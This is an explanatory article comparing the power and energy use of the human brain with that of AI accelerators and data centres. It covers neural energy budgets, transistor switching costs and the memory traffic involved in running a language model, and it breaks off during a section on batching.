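# The human brain and digital hardware: why their energy use and physical form differ, and why comparing them by weight or size misleads

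## The brain, the computer and the units used to compare them

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. The computers that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models weigh tonnes and draw from several kilowatts to many megawatts (a kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million). Neuroscientists, engineers and journalists often compare these numbers, usually to show how efficient the brain is or how wasteful the computers are. The gap is real, but published estimates of its size vary enormously depending on what the writer counted for the brain and for the computers.

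*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of how the brain uses its fuel, puts the brain's power use at about 17 watts and that of a large computing cluster (many computers wired together to work as one) at about 2 megawatts. It describes the difference as "up to six orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), which would be a ratio of up to a million. But 2,000,000 divided by 17 is about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude, so the phrase overstates the ratio more than eightfold. The philosopher Chirimuuta quotes the phrase in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, in a footnote to an argument that digital computing is inherently less efficient than living tissue.

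Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made a bolder comparison in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. He wrote that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop, a billion billion (10^18) mathematical operations per second, on 20 watts. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, needs 20 megawatts for an exaflop, so on these figures the brain is a million times more efficient. When a reader asked under the article what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan replied that his calculation was back-of-the-envelope. He added that researchers' estimates run from 10^15 to 10^18 and that they still dispute how much information a single nerve pulse carries. At the lowest estimate, Frontier would need only 20 kilowatts to match the brain, which would make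 the brain a thousand times more efficient. Spalding (2026), in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, repeated the exaflop and the million for a popular audience but left out Madhavan's reply.

The claim is older than the current AI boom. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, cites a press release in which the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen said that the brain performs 10^16 "calculations" per second on 10 watts and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt (a billion watts), a hundred million times as much power. Boahen's hypothetical computer would perform ten million operations per joule (the basic unit of energy), while Frontier performs about fifty billion, so some of the difference between the 2006 ratio and Madhavan's comes from seventeen years of improvements in chips.

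### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, explains that a neuron receives signals from its neighbours through junctions called synapses and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when their combined effect crosses a threshold. The spike then travels to the next set of synapses. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass on signals, and much of what a brain has learned is stored in those strengths. A synapse therefore stores a value and applies it in the same place.

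Counts of synapses are much less certain than counts of neurons. Dickman (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives 100 trillion, while the online explainer *Your brain runs on a light bulb* gives roughly 1,000 trillion. For 86 billion neurons, these figures imply an average of about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses each. Estimates of the brain's computing that multiply synapses by firing rate therefore have a tenfold uncertainty from the synapse count alone.

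In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neuron. Their model cell adds up the activity of its neighbours, counting some as more important than others, and produces an output that depends on the total. Today's artificial neural networks descend from this model, as does the convention of treating one spike arriving at one synapse (a synaptic operation) as comparable to one multiplication and one addition in a chip. That convention is contested. Chirimuuta objects that a spike's end result at a synapse is the release of chemicals, and that describing only the electrical pulses leaves out the chemical half of the signalling.

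### Transistors, accelerators and data centres

A digital chip consists of transistors, switches a few tens of nanometres across that are either on or off. Each flip uses a little energy. The Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies have used to train language models, has 80 billion transistors. That is close to the brain's number of neurons, but the similarity is a coincidence and doesn't make the two comparable, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers takes thousands of transistors, while a single neuron combines the inputs of thousands of synapses.

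In an ordinary computer, the memory that stores data is separate from the processor that does the arithmetic, so every calculation requires moving data between them. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, a term the computer scientist John Backus introduced in 1978. The H100 is an accelerator, a type of chip that does the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. Accelerators keep fast memory close to the processor, so data still has to move, but over a shorter distance.

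One H100 draws about 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. A server holds several accelerators, a cabinet called a rack holds a stack of servers, and a data centre holds many racks. Two megawatts, the power of the cluster in Jamadar and colleagues' comparison, could run at most about 2,900 H100s, and fewer in practice, since the ordinary processors, network and cooling also need electricity. The largest data centres are the "hyperscale" ones of the big technology companies. The roughly 400 in the United States together use almost as much electricity in a year as Michigan or Tennessee, according to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026). Much of that electricity goes to work other than AI, such as storage, web services and video.

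A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, which play the same part as connection strengths in the brain. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To produce a token, the accelerators multiply the signals passing through the network by the weights and add up the results. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model that uses 100 billion weights to produce a token therefore needs about 200 billion FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition per weight.

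FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second, is the usual measure of a computer's speed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the same measure in a report estimating the brain's capacity. In defining it, the foundation cautioned that computers also need other resources, such as memory, to do a task. Two machines with equal FLOP/s can perform very differently if one spends its time waiting for data.

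### Power and energy

Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule per second. The total energy a device uses is its power multiplied by its running time. Electricity meters count energy in watt-hours. A watt-hour is one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules. A brain that runs at 20 watts for a day uses 20 × 24 = 480 watt-hours, which is 1.73 million joules, or about 410 of the kilocalories printed on food labels.

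People who write about the brain often confuse power with energy. Dickman calls 20 watts "roughly the amount of energy consumed by the human brain each day", but 20 watts is the rate at which the brain uses energy, which adds up to 480 watt-hours a day. Spalding gives the daily energy as about 340 kilocalories, or 0.4 kilowatt-hours, but this corresponds to 16 or 17 watts rather than the 20 in the headline.

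Slips like these do little harm. A more serious mistake is to compare the energy used to train an AI model with the 20-watt power of a waking brain, as *Your brain runs on a light bulb* does. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that a cluster draws 20 megawatts for 100 days to train a model. The run uses 48 gigawatt-hours (48 billion watt-hours). Dividing that energy by 20 watts gives the length of time one brain could run on it, about 274,000 years, rather than an efficiency ratio.

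A ratio between the two requires measuring both as power or both as energy. The cluster draws a million times as much power as the brain. Comparing energy requires deciding how long the brain's own "training" lasts. Over twenty years at 20 watts, the brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, and the cluster's training run used about 14,000 times as much. Choosing a different number of years would change the energy ratio.

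In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in India that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing some 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). That food feeds the whole body, so his count is about five times larger than one for the brain alone.

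Altman preferred to compare the energy a person uses to answer a question with the energy a trained model uses, which at least puts both in the same units. He thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. In June 2025 he had put a ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in 61 seconds. That figure predates GPT-5 and later models, and it comes from the head of the company that sells ChatGPT. The comparison also leaves open whether a minute of human thought and a chatbot's reply are equivalent work.

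### Where the 20 watts comes from

Most statements of the 20-watt figure come from multiplying the body's resting power by the brain's share of it. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Ling (2001), in *Power of a Human Brain*, applies that 20% to a typical adult's 100 watts and gets 20 watts. The same page also starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, which gives 116 watts for the body and 23.3 for the brain. The 23.3-watt figure is probably too high, because the calculation applies a share measured at rest to a whole day's food, including the energy the person burned while walking around.

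Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* starts from a resting rate of 1,300 kilocalories a day, which is low and would suit a small adult. That is 63 watts for the body and, at one fifth of the total, 12.6 watts for the brain. It is one source of the "12 watts" that appears in some articles. The other estimates also give the brain one fifth and differ only in the body's resting rate.

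Physiologists have also measured the brain's consumption more directly, by comparing the blood that enters it with the blood that leaves. The entry *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, quotes a review by the physiologist Louis Sokoloff that gives a rate of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute, or 49 millilitres a minute for a brain of 1,400 grams. That is almost 20% of the resting body's total oxygen consumption.

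A companion entry, BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, gives figures for calculating the brain's power use without assuming anything about the rest of the body. Every minute, 100 grams of brain take up 31 micromoles of glucose (a micromole is a fixed number of molecules) and 156 micromoles of oxygen. Burning one molecule of glucose completely takes six molecules of oxygen, so there is enough oxygen to burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles, and the other 5, about 16%, go unburned. Complete combustion of glucose releases about 2.8 joules per micromole. For a 1,400-gram brain, the glucose taken up would therefore provide about 20 watts if it were all burned, and the glucose that is burned provides about 17.

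This may be why some careful sources give 17 watts and others 20, since the lower figure fits the fuel the brain burns and the higher one fits the fuel delivered to it. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) describes the familiar 20 watts as the glucose available to the brain. Their 0.2 watts covers only what they class as computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and leaves out the much larger amount of energy used to send signals over long distances.

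Jamadar and colleagues report that a demanding task raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5%, or less than one watt. A single figure for the brain's power use therefore works whether an adult is resting or concentrating. It works less well for children, whose brains use up to half of the body's basal energy at the peak of early development.

Any value from 12 to 23 watts for the brain's power use is precise enough for comparisons with computers, because this twofold range is small next to the thousandfold range in Madhavan's estimates of how much computing the brain does.

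### Two separate questions

A brain can run on 20 watts, while AI hardware needs kilowatts. The difference depends on how far and how fast signals travel, where each machine keeps its memory, and how exact each operation has to be. These are matters of physics and engineering, so the difference can be fully explained without deciding which machine thinks better.

What a ratio measures depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Jamadar and colleagues' figure of 118,000 is the power of one computer cluster, doing unspecified work for an unspecified number of users, divided by the power of one brain. Madhavan's figure of a million compares operations per joule, and the brain's operations are an estimate. Madhavan's article also compares power use on a specific task, the board game Go. The systems that beat the best human players draw tens of thousands of watts, while a grandmaster's brain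 draws 20. The ratio is a thousand or somewhat more, but the grandmaster's 20 watts also support breathing, balance and vision.

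## Where the brain's energy goes

Nearly all of the brain's 20 watts comes from glucose, which reaches brain cells through a network of capillaries. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) estimates that this network is about 400 miles long. The supply has to be continuous because brain cells store very little energy. Even a brief interruption can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and the death of neurons, according to Jamadar and colleagues.

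Cells break down glucose and use the energy to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the molecule that powers most of the work inside a cell. The first stage of the breakdown, glycolysis, needs no oxygen and yields two ATP per molecule of glucose. The later stages use oxygen and bring the total to about 30. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, making each ATP takes about 1.55 × 10^-19 joules of the glucose's energy. About half of that energy ends up in the ATP, and the rest becomes heat.

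### How a signal uses energy

Most of the ATP goes to pumps in the neuron's outer membrane. The pumps push sodium ions (charged atoms) out of the cell and pull potassium ions in, which keeps the inside of a resting neuron at a negative voltage relative to the outside, called the resting potential. During a spike, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the voltage briefly reverses, until potassium flows out and restores it. When the spike reaches a synapse, the synapse may release a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the next neuron and lets sodium into that cell too.

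The ions flow through the channels without using ATP, but the pumps need ATP to move them back. The pumps use one ATP for every three sodium ions they remove. Some sodium also leaks into silent neurons, so the pumps have to keep working there too. Cells use smaller amounts of ATP to release and recycle glutamate, and some more for housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and carrying materials along their fibres.

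### Grey matter and white matter

Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, their local wiring and most of the synapses. White matter consists mainly of long axons, the fibres that carry spikes between regions, and their fatty insulation, myelin. To work out how each tissue uses ATP, researchers estimate how many ions cross the membrane in each kind of event, convert that number to ATP use and multiply by an assumed firing rate. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) did this for rat grey matter in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. Jamadar and colleagues give budgets for both tissues.

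| Tissue | Synapses and spikes | Resting potentials | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat grey matter (Howarth and colleagues) | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Grey matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | 70% | 20% | 11% |
| White matter (Jamadar and colleagues) | 18% | 58% | 24% |

In Jamadar and colleagues' energy budget for grey matter, transmission at synapses uses 49% of the ATP and spikes use only 9%. White matter has few synapses, and most of its ATP goes to maintaining the voltage across axon membranes, whether or not the axons are carrying spikes.

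All these percentages come from models based on recordings of ion currents. Nobody has measured how much ATP each process uses in a living human brain. Changing the models' inputs can change the results a lot. Earlier budgets assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, a figure from a 1975 study of the squid's giant axon, where inward and outward currents overlap and partly cancel. Recordings from mammalian neurons in 2009 put the factor at 1.24. In Howarth and colleagues' model, which counts resting potentials as signalling, that change alone cut spikes' share of signalling energy from 47% to 21% and raised the share of currents in receiving neurons from 34% to 50%.

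The model also underestimates the total, predicting 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of rat grey matter per minute, while measurements give 33 to 50. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely reason is that housekeeping uses more than the quarter of the total they had to assume. Other researchers have put it as high as half.

White matter takes up about a third as much glucose as grey matter, according to *Axons*, a commentary in the journal eLife. *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain* reports that people's grey matter uses ATP three times as fast as their white matter, based on magnetic scans that detect the phosphorus in ATP. Glucose supplies the energy to make ATP, so the two methods measure different stages of the same process, and their agreement is good evidence for the threefold difference. Neither measurement shows how white matter divides its energy among different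 uses.

The split also varies within grey matter. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons, the great majority of them tiny granule cells with very long, thin axons. In Howarth and colleagues' model of the cerebellum, maintaining resting potentials uses 54% of the signalling energy, compared with 20% in the cortex.

### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated the firing rate from the measured energy use of the human cortex, whereas most modellers choose a firing rate and calculate the energy use.

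He first calculated the energy used by one spike. By his estimate, the average neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and connects to 17,500 synapses, about half of which fail to respond to any given spike. Removing the sodium that enters the receiving neurons takes 1.2 billion ATP molecules. Sending the spike along the neuron's own axon and branches takes another 0.9 billion, and releasing and recycling the glutamate takes about 0.2 billion. He put the total at 2.4 billion, of which the pumps use 2.2 billion.

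Next he worked out what the cortex has available:

- The cortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose, that makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP a minute.
- About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, goes to the sodium pumps. The estimate comes from experiments in which researchers disabled the pumps with a drug and energy use fell by about 50%.
- Maintaining the resting potentials of 19 billion neurons and a similar number of glia (the brain's supporting cells) takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.

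Sharing that remainder among the neurons gives the average rate the cortex can sustain:

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (1.9 × 10^10 neurons × 60 seconds × 2.2 × 10^9 ATP) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

That is one spike per neuron every six seconds.

Producing one ATP molecule takes 1.55 × 10^-19 joules of glucose energy, so a spike uses about 0.37 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). About half of that energy is carried by the ATP itself. At Lennie's rate, the whole cortex fires about 3 billion spikes a second, which takes about 1.1 watts. The cortex uses nearly 9 watts in total, or 44% of the brain's energy.

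Lennie's supplementary figures suggest that his estimated rate depends heavily on the pumps' share of the cortex's ATP, although he wrote that no single source of error would change the rate much. The rate drops to 0.02 spikes per second if the pumps take 40% instead of 50%, and rises to 0.30 if they take 60%. Published estimates of the share cover the whole range from 40% to 60%. The rate is this sensitive because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. The squid correction matters less. Lennie took his figure for the energy needed to send a spike from the older budget, and replacing the factor of four with 1.24 would raise his rate from 0.16 to about 0.22. When he set several inputs at once to values that lower the energy per spike or raise the energy available, the rate was still only 0.94.

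In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018) compared calculated budgets with scans that use a heavy form of carbon to trace the brain's chemistry. They estimated that neurons in the awake human cortex fire about 1.2 times a second, which is higher than Lennie's estimate but a quarter of the rate in rats. At Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP per spike, this rate would use about 96% of the cortex's ATP, leaving almost nothing for resting potentials or housekeeping. After the squid correction, spikes would use about 70%, which happens to match the signalling share in Jamadar and colleagues' budget. In Lennie's own budget, spikes account for only 13% of the cortex's energy. Estimates of how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling therefore differ mostly because estimates of how often neurons fire differ. The true rate is probably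 between a few tenths of a spike and a little over one spike per second.

Comparing species also suggests that human neurons fire rarely. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose use of six species of rodents and primates, including humans, by their numbers of neurons. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human as in a rat, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. If a human neuron uses about as much energy as a rat's but needs more for each spike, it has to fire less often.

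### Why only a few neurons can be busy at once

Individual neurons can fire much faster than these averages, and in monkeys performing a task, some briefly reach 100 spikes a second. The whole cortex can't fire that fast, because its energy supply hardly changes with what a person is doing. By Lennie's calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second across all cortical neurons would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

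The cortex can therefore have many neurons firing slowly or a few firing fast. Lennie counted ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. With an average of 0.16 spikes per second, the energy budget allows about one neuron in 312 (50 divided by 0.16) to signal strongly at any moment, or about 60 million neurons. All the others would have to stay silent. With Yu and colleagues' average of 1.2, it would be one in 42. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which few neurons are active at once, sparse firing or sparse coding.

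Measurements of the visual cortex provide a partial check. Its glucose use rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to looking at a rich flickering pattern. Lennie calculated that the extra energy would be enough for between one in 63 and one in 25 of its neurons to fire strongly, depending on how active they had been in the dark. So even in a strongly stimulated part of the cortex, only a few per cent of the neurons seem to fire strongly at one time.

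Sparse firing also suits a brain in which spikes use a lot of energy. A neuron that fires ten spikes in a fifth of a second uses more than a hundred times as much energy as one that stays at rest for the same period. Theorists had already studied what fraction of a group of neurons should be active to represent the most information per unit of energy, and with Lennie's energy figures the answer is about 3%. The cortex doesn't have enough energy for even this level of activity everywhere. If 3% of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at once.

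Lennie concluded that the brain must shift energy between regions according to the task, and he suggested that this is one reason attention is limited. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) relies on this shift. Blood flow rises in the regions that are working harder, and fMRI detects the local changes in blood flow and oxygen.

In comparisons with computers, the number of synapses gives only an upper bound on how much the brain is doing, because most synapses are idle at any given moment. Any estimate of the brain's operations per second has to assume an average firing rate.

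### Computation and communication

The budgets so far divide energy among physical processes. William Levy and Victoria Calvert instead divided it between computation, or working something out, and communication, or passing the result on. Their 2020 version estimated 0.2 watts for cortical computation and more than 20 times as much for communication. The revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), estimated 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, 35 times as much. These figures count the energy in ATP and leave out the energy lost as heat when cells make it. Counted as glucose energy, the 0.1 watts would be about 0.2.

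The result depends heavily on what counts as computation. As *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary published alongside the paper, explains, communication means carrying information without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation means turning an input into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as adding up its inputs, making an estimate about whatever caused them, and encoding that estimate in the time between spikes. One example is a neuron in the visual cortex that signals the presence of a horizontal bar.

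In the energy accounts, computation covers the ATP needed to pump out the ions that enter a neuron through its excitatory synapses between one spike and the next. Communication covers the ATP needed for spikes, for releasing and recycling transmitter, and for maintaining the resting potential of the axons. It includes spikes that travel a few millimetres to a neighbouring cell, so the category is broader than the phrase "long-distance communication" suggests.

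Balasubramanian accepts the definition and considers estimation and prediction general enough to cover the other common views of what neurons do, such as that they act as logic gates. He also thinks the result makes explicit what older budgets already implied, because spikes and their effects at synapses dominated those budgets too. This second point is weaker, because the older budgets attributed much of the energy to currents in the receiving neurons, and Levy and Calvert count the excitatory part of those currents as computation.

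Lennie estimated that reversing the synaptic currents caused by each spike takes 1.2 billion ATP molecules. At 0.16 spikes per second, this would take about 0.3 watts of ATP across the whole cortex, three times Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts for computation. At 1.2 spikes per second it would take more than 2 watts, and communication would use far less than 35 times as much energy as computation. Levy and Calvert's figure can therefore be right only if synaptic currents are much smaller or rarer than Lennie assumed.

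Under an earlier definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) assigned 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication and one part in 50,000 to computation, compared with about one part in 36 under the 2021 definition. In every version of Levy's work, the cortex uses more energy sending signals than combining them, but arguments about efficiency shouldn't rely much on the size of the ratio. Levy and Calvert estimate that neural computation, even at 0.1 watts, uses about 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy.

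The two categories together account for only 3.6 of the brain's 20 watts. The rest includes heat from making ATP, energy used by the parts of the brain outside the cortex, and maintenance. Balasubramanian reports that Levy and Calvert also estimate that 27% of the cortex's energy goes to processes associated with building synapses, such as making new membrane. He interprets this as the energy needed for continued learning.

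### What hard thinking adds

According to Jamadar and colleagues, a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by about 5% over its resting level. Much of the evidence on how tasks change the brain's fuel use comes from positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers inject a weakly radioactive substance similar to glucose, which brain cells take up like glucose but can't break down beyond the first steps. It stays trapped in the cells, where a scanner detects its radiation. The signal is strongest in the regions that take up the most glucose.

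The whole-brain increase is small partly because the changes are local and partly because they offset each other. Regions involved in a task use more glucose, while a group of regions called the default mode network uses less until the task is over. Making a task harder adds little to the increase. In one of the studies that Jamadar and colleagues review, most of the change came when people went from resting to an easy version of a task.

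The extra 5% is a measure of glucose, and the increase in ATP may be smaller. Theriault et al. (2023) point out that stimulation and mental tasks make metabolism less efficient, because glucose use rises by more than oxygen use. Glucose that cells process without oxygen yields 2 ATP per molecule instead of 30. If cells processed all the extra glucose this way, a 5% rise in glucose use would add only about 0.3% to the brain's ATP. The real increase is probably between 0.3% and 5%, and PET with imitation glucose can't show where in that range it falls because cells process the tracer only through the first steps of metabolism.

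Hard thinking therefore adds at most about a watt to the brain's power use, but it also depends on the energy the brain uses at rest. A resting brain maintains the voltages that make a fast response possible, consolidates memories and keeps up a good deal of spontaneous activity. Jamadar and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that a brain with much quieter neurons would save energy but respond slowly and inefficiently when a task began. They caution that much of the work on these trade-offs relies on modelling.

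A working brain uses 20 watts, but playing chess instead of staring out of a window adds one watt at most. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about running the whole brain or about the extra power a task requires. For a Go grandmaster playing a computer, the smaller figure would make the brain look about twenty times more efficient than the usual one does. A fair comparison would also subtract the computer's idle power.

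## Where a digital chip's energy goes

A chip uses most of its energy to move electric charge, as does a neuron, which pumps ions back across its membrane. In a chip, charge flows from the power supply onto a transistor's gate or a wire to turn a 0 into a 1, then drains away to turn the 1 back into a 0. The charge required is the voltage, V, times the capacitance, C, which is the charge the gate or wire holds per volt.

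Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V takes a charge of C × V. The supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it provides CV² of energy. Half of this becomes heat during charging, and the other half is stored on the wire and becomes heat when the wire discharges. A full cycle from 0 to 1 and back therefore turns CV² into heat, half with each change. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) uses ½CV² for the energy of sending one bit down a wire. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) gives the power instead, which is CV² multiplied by the number of cycles per second.

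Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculated that one of today's most advanced transistors has a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads and a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). A switching energy of 30 attojoules implies a supply of about 0.7 volts.

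### Why the voltage stopped falling

Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves more than reducing any other factor by the same proportion. Chips ran on 5 volts in the 1980s and about 1.2 volts by the mid-2000s, and that drop alone cut switching energy about seventeenfold.

Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had worked out in the 1970s why this went so smoothly. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lowers the voltage by 30%. Capacitance falls by 30% and V² by half, so a switch takes about a third of the energy. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 40% faster. The chip's power changes by the product of these factors (0.34 × 2.04 × 1.43), which is 1, so the chip does nearly three times as much work on the same power.

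This stopped around 2004, according to *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by one of the designers of Google's AI chips. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and lowering the voltage at which it turns on increases this leakage exponentially, by up to tenfold for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. Designers could keep lowering the supply voltage only by making transistors slow or leaky, so they nearly stopped lowering it. Chips of the 45-nanometre generation, which went on sale around 2008, ran at about 0.9 volts. Lowering that to 0.7 volts has reduced V² by only about 40%.

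With the voltage fixed, the same 30% shrink reduces switching energy by only 30% while doubling the number of transistors that fit on a chip. A chip of unchanged size and clock speed then draws about 40% more power with every generation. Clock speeds, which Hennessy traces from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz over four decades, stopped rising. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, concluded that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on computing performance, and he called for specialised chips in response (Horowitz, 2014).

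If all 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 went through a 40-attojoule cycle 1.5 billion times a second, the chip would draw roughly 4,800 watts, not counting the wires. That is about seven times its actual 700 watts. Most of a chip's transistors therefore have to be idle at any moment, much as most of the cortex's neurons have to be silent. The next section covers how engineers remove even 700 watts of heat from a chip.

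### Energy per action

Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes thousands of switching events. Mamaluy and colleagues put the energy for the logic alone at 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ), depending mostly on how many digits the numbers have. At 40 attojoules a switch, 0.1 pJ is enough for 2,500 switches.

Moving the numbers takes energy too. A wire's capacitance grows with its length, so the energy per bit grows at least in proportion to the distance. Lee and Bruck note that long wires also need circuits to boost the signal, which makes the energy grow faster than the distance.

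| Action | Energy (pJ) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 | 45-nanometre chips (Jouppi, from Horowitz) |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1, later 0.03 | 45- and 7-nanometre chips (Lee and Bruck) |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7, later 1.3 | 45- and 7-nanometre chips (Lee and Bruck) |
| Multiply and add, logic only | 0.1–5 | Current chips (Mamaluy and colleagues) |
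| Read from on-chip memory (cache) | 10–100 | 45-nanometre chips (Lee and Bruck) |
| Carry 64 bits across a large chip | 40–80 | Typical engineering estimates |
| Send 64 bits to another chip | 64–640 | Typical engineering estimates |
| Read 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | 250–450 | Memory packaged next to the processor (Lee and Bruck) |
| Read 64 bits from ordinary main memory | about 1,300 | Separate memory chips (Lee and Bruck) |

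Articles on AI's energy use often reduce this table to one comparison. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version, in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (0.02 pJ) and fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules (1,300 pJ), roughly 64,000 times as much. The paper credits the comparison to a review by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and colleagues.

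The review's figure for memory energy goes back to at least 2014, when Horowitz put a 64-bit read from main memory at 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for 45-nanometre chips. Google's engineers still used 1,300 pJ in 2021. Because memory barely improved while the energy of an addition fell from 0.1 pJ to 0.03 and then to 0.02, the ratio of memory-read energy to addition energy rose from 13,000 to 43,000 and then to about 65,000. Lee and Bruck keep the 1,300 pJ figure for the newer DDR5 memory, but they also say DDR5 uses about 20% less power than its predecessor, which would put the figure nearer 1,000 pJ.

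The ratio of 64,000 is misleading for AI because it compares the common operation that uses the least energy with the common memory that uses the most. AI accelerators mostly multiply, and they keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory. On a 7-nanometre chip, reading 64 bits from that memory takes 190 to 340 times as much energy as one 32-bit floating-point multiplication. How much this matters depends on how many calculations the chip does with each number it fetches.

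### One token through a large model

OpenAI's GPT-3 dates from 2020, but it is a convenient example because the company published its dimensions, which Mamaluy and colleagues list. The model has 96 layers, and each passes a list of 12,288 numbers to the next. Each layer multiplies that list by grids of weights. Four grids of 12,288 by 12,288 handle attention, the step that relates the current token to earlier ones, and two grids of 12,288 by 49,152 process the result. That makes 1.8 billion weights per layer and 174 billion in all.

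GPT-3's weights fill 174 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the model needs three H100s. The chip itself has only 50 megabytes of cache and 34 megabytes of registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units directly (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025, *More than MACs*). A single layer of GPT-3 is more than twenty times as large as the cache and registers combined.

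To produce one token, the chip copies a portion of the first layer's weights from memory into the cache and registers, multiplies them by the signal, adds up the products and overwrites those weights with the next portion. It repeats this through all 96 layers, and the last layer's output determines the token. Because the weights have been overwritten, the chip has to copy the same 174 gigabytes again for the next token.

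At the H100's top memory speed of 3.3 terabytes a second, the copying takes 53 milliseconds. The 348 billion FLOPs of arithmetic would take about a third of a millisecond at Nvidia's stated rate of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

The energy use is nearly as lopsided. Reading 174 gigabytes at 250 to 450 pJ per 64 bits takes 5.4 to 9.8 joules. The arithmetic takes 0.17 joules if each multiply-and-add uses 1 pJ, a mid-range value for current chips. Passing the signal from one H100 to the next takes a few millionths of a joule, because the signal has 12,288 numbers while there are billions of weights. Links between chips use a lot of energy per bit, but few bits cross them when each chip holds whole layers.

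Lee and Bruck describe the brain as the opposite case, an organ where most of the energy "fuels compute" and little goes to moving data. Their evidence is weak, because they take the brain's speed from Madhavan's back-of-the-envelope estimate of an exaflop, and Levy and Calvert reach the opposite conclusion, that the cortex uses far more energy on communication than on computation. Wu and colleagues also treat communication as using more energy than computation, in both brains and machines. The difference is that an accelerator has to move both signals and connection strengths, while in the brain spikes travel and the connection strengths stay in the synapses.

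### Batching

Operators reduce the energy used per user to load weights by serving many users at once. After the chip loads a portion of the weights, it can multiply them by the signals of 10 or 100 conversations before overwriting them, and the loading takes the same energy however many there are.

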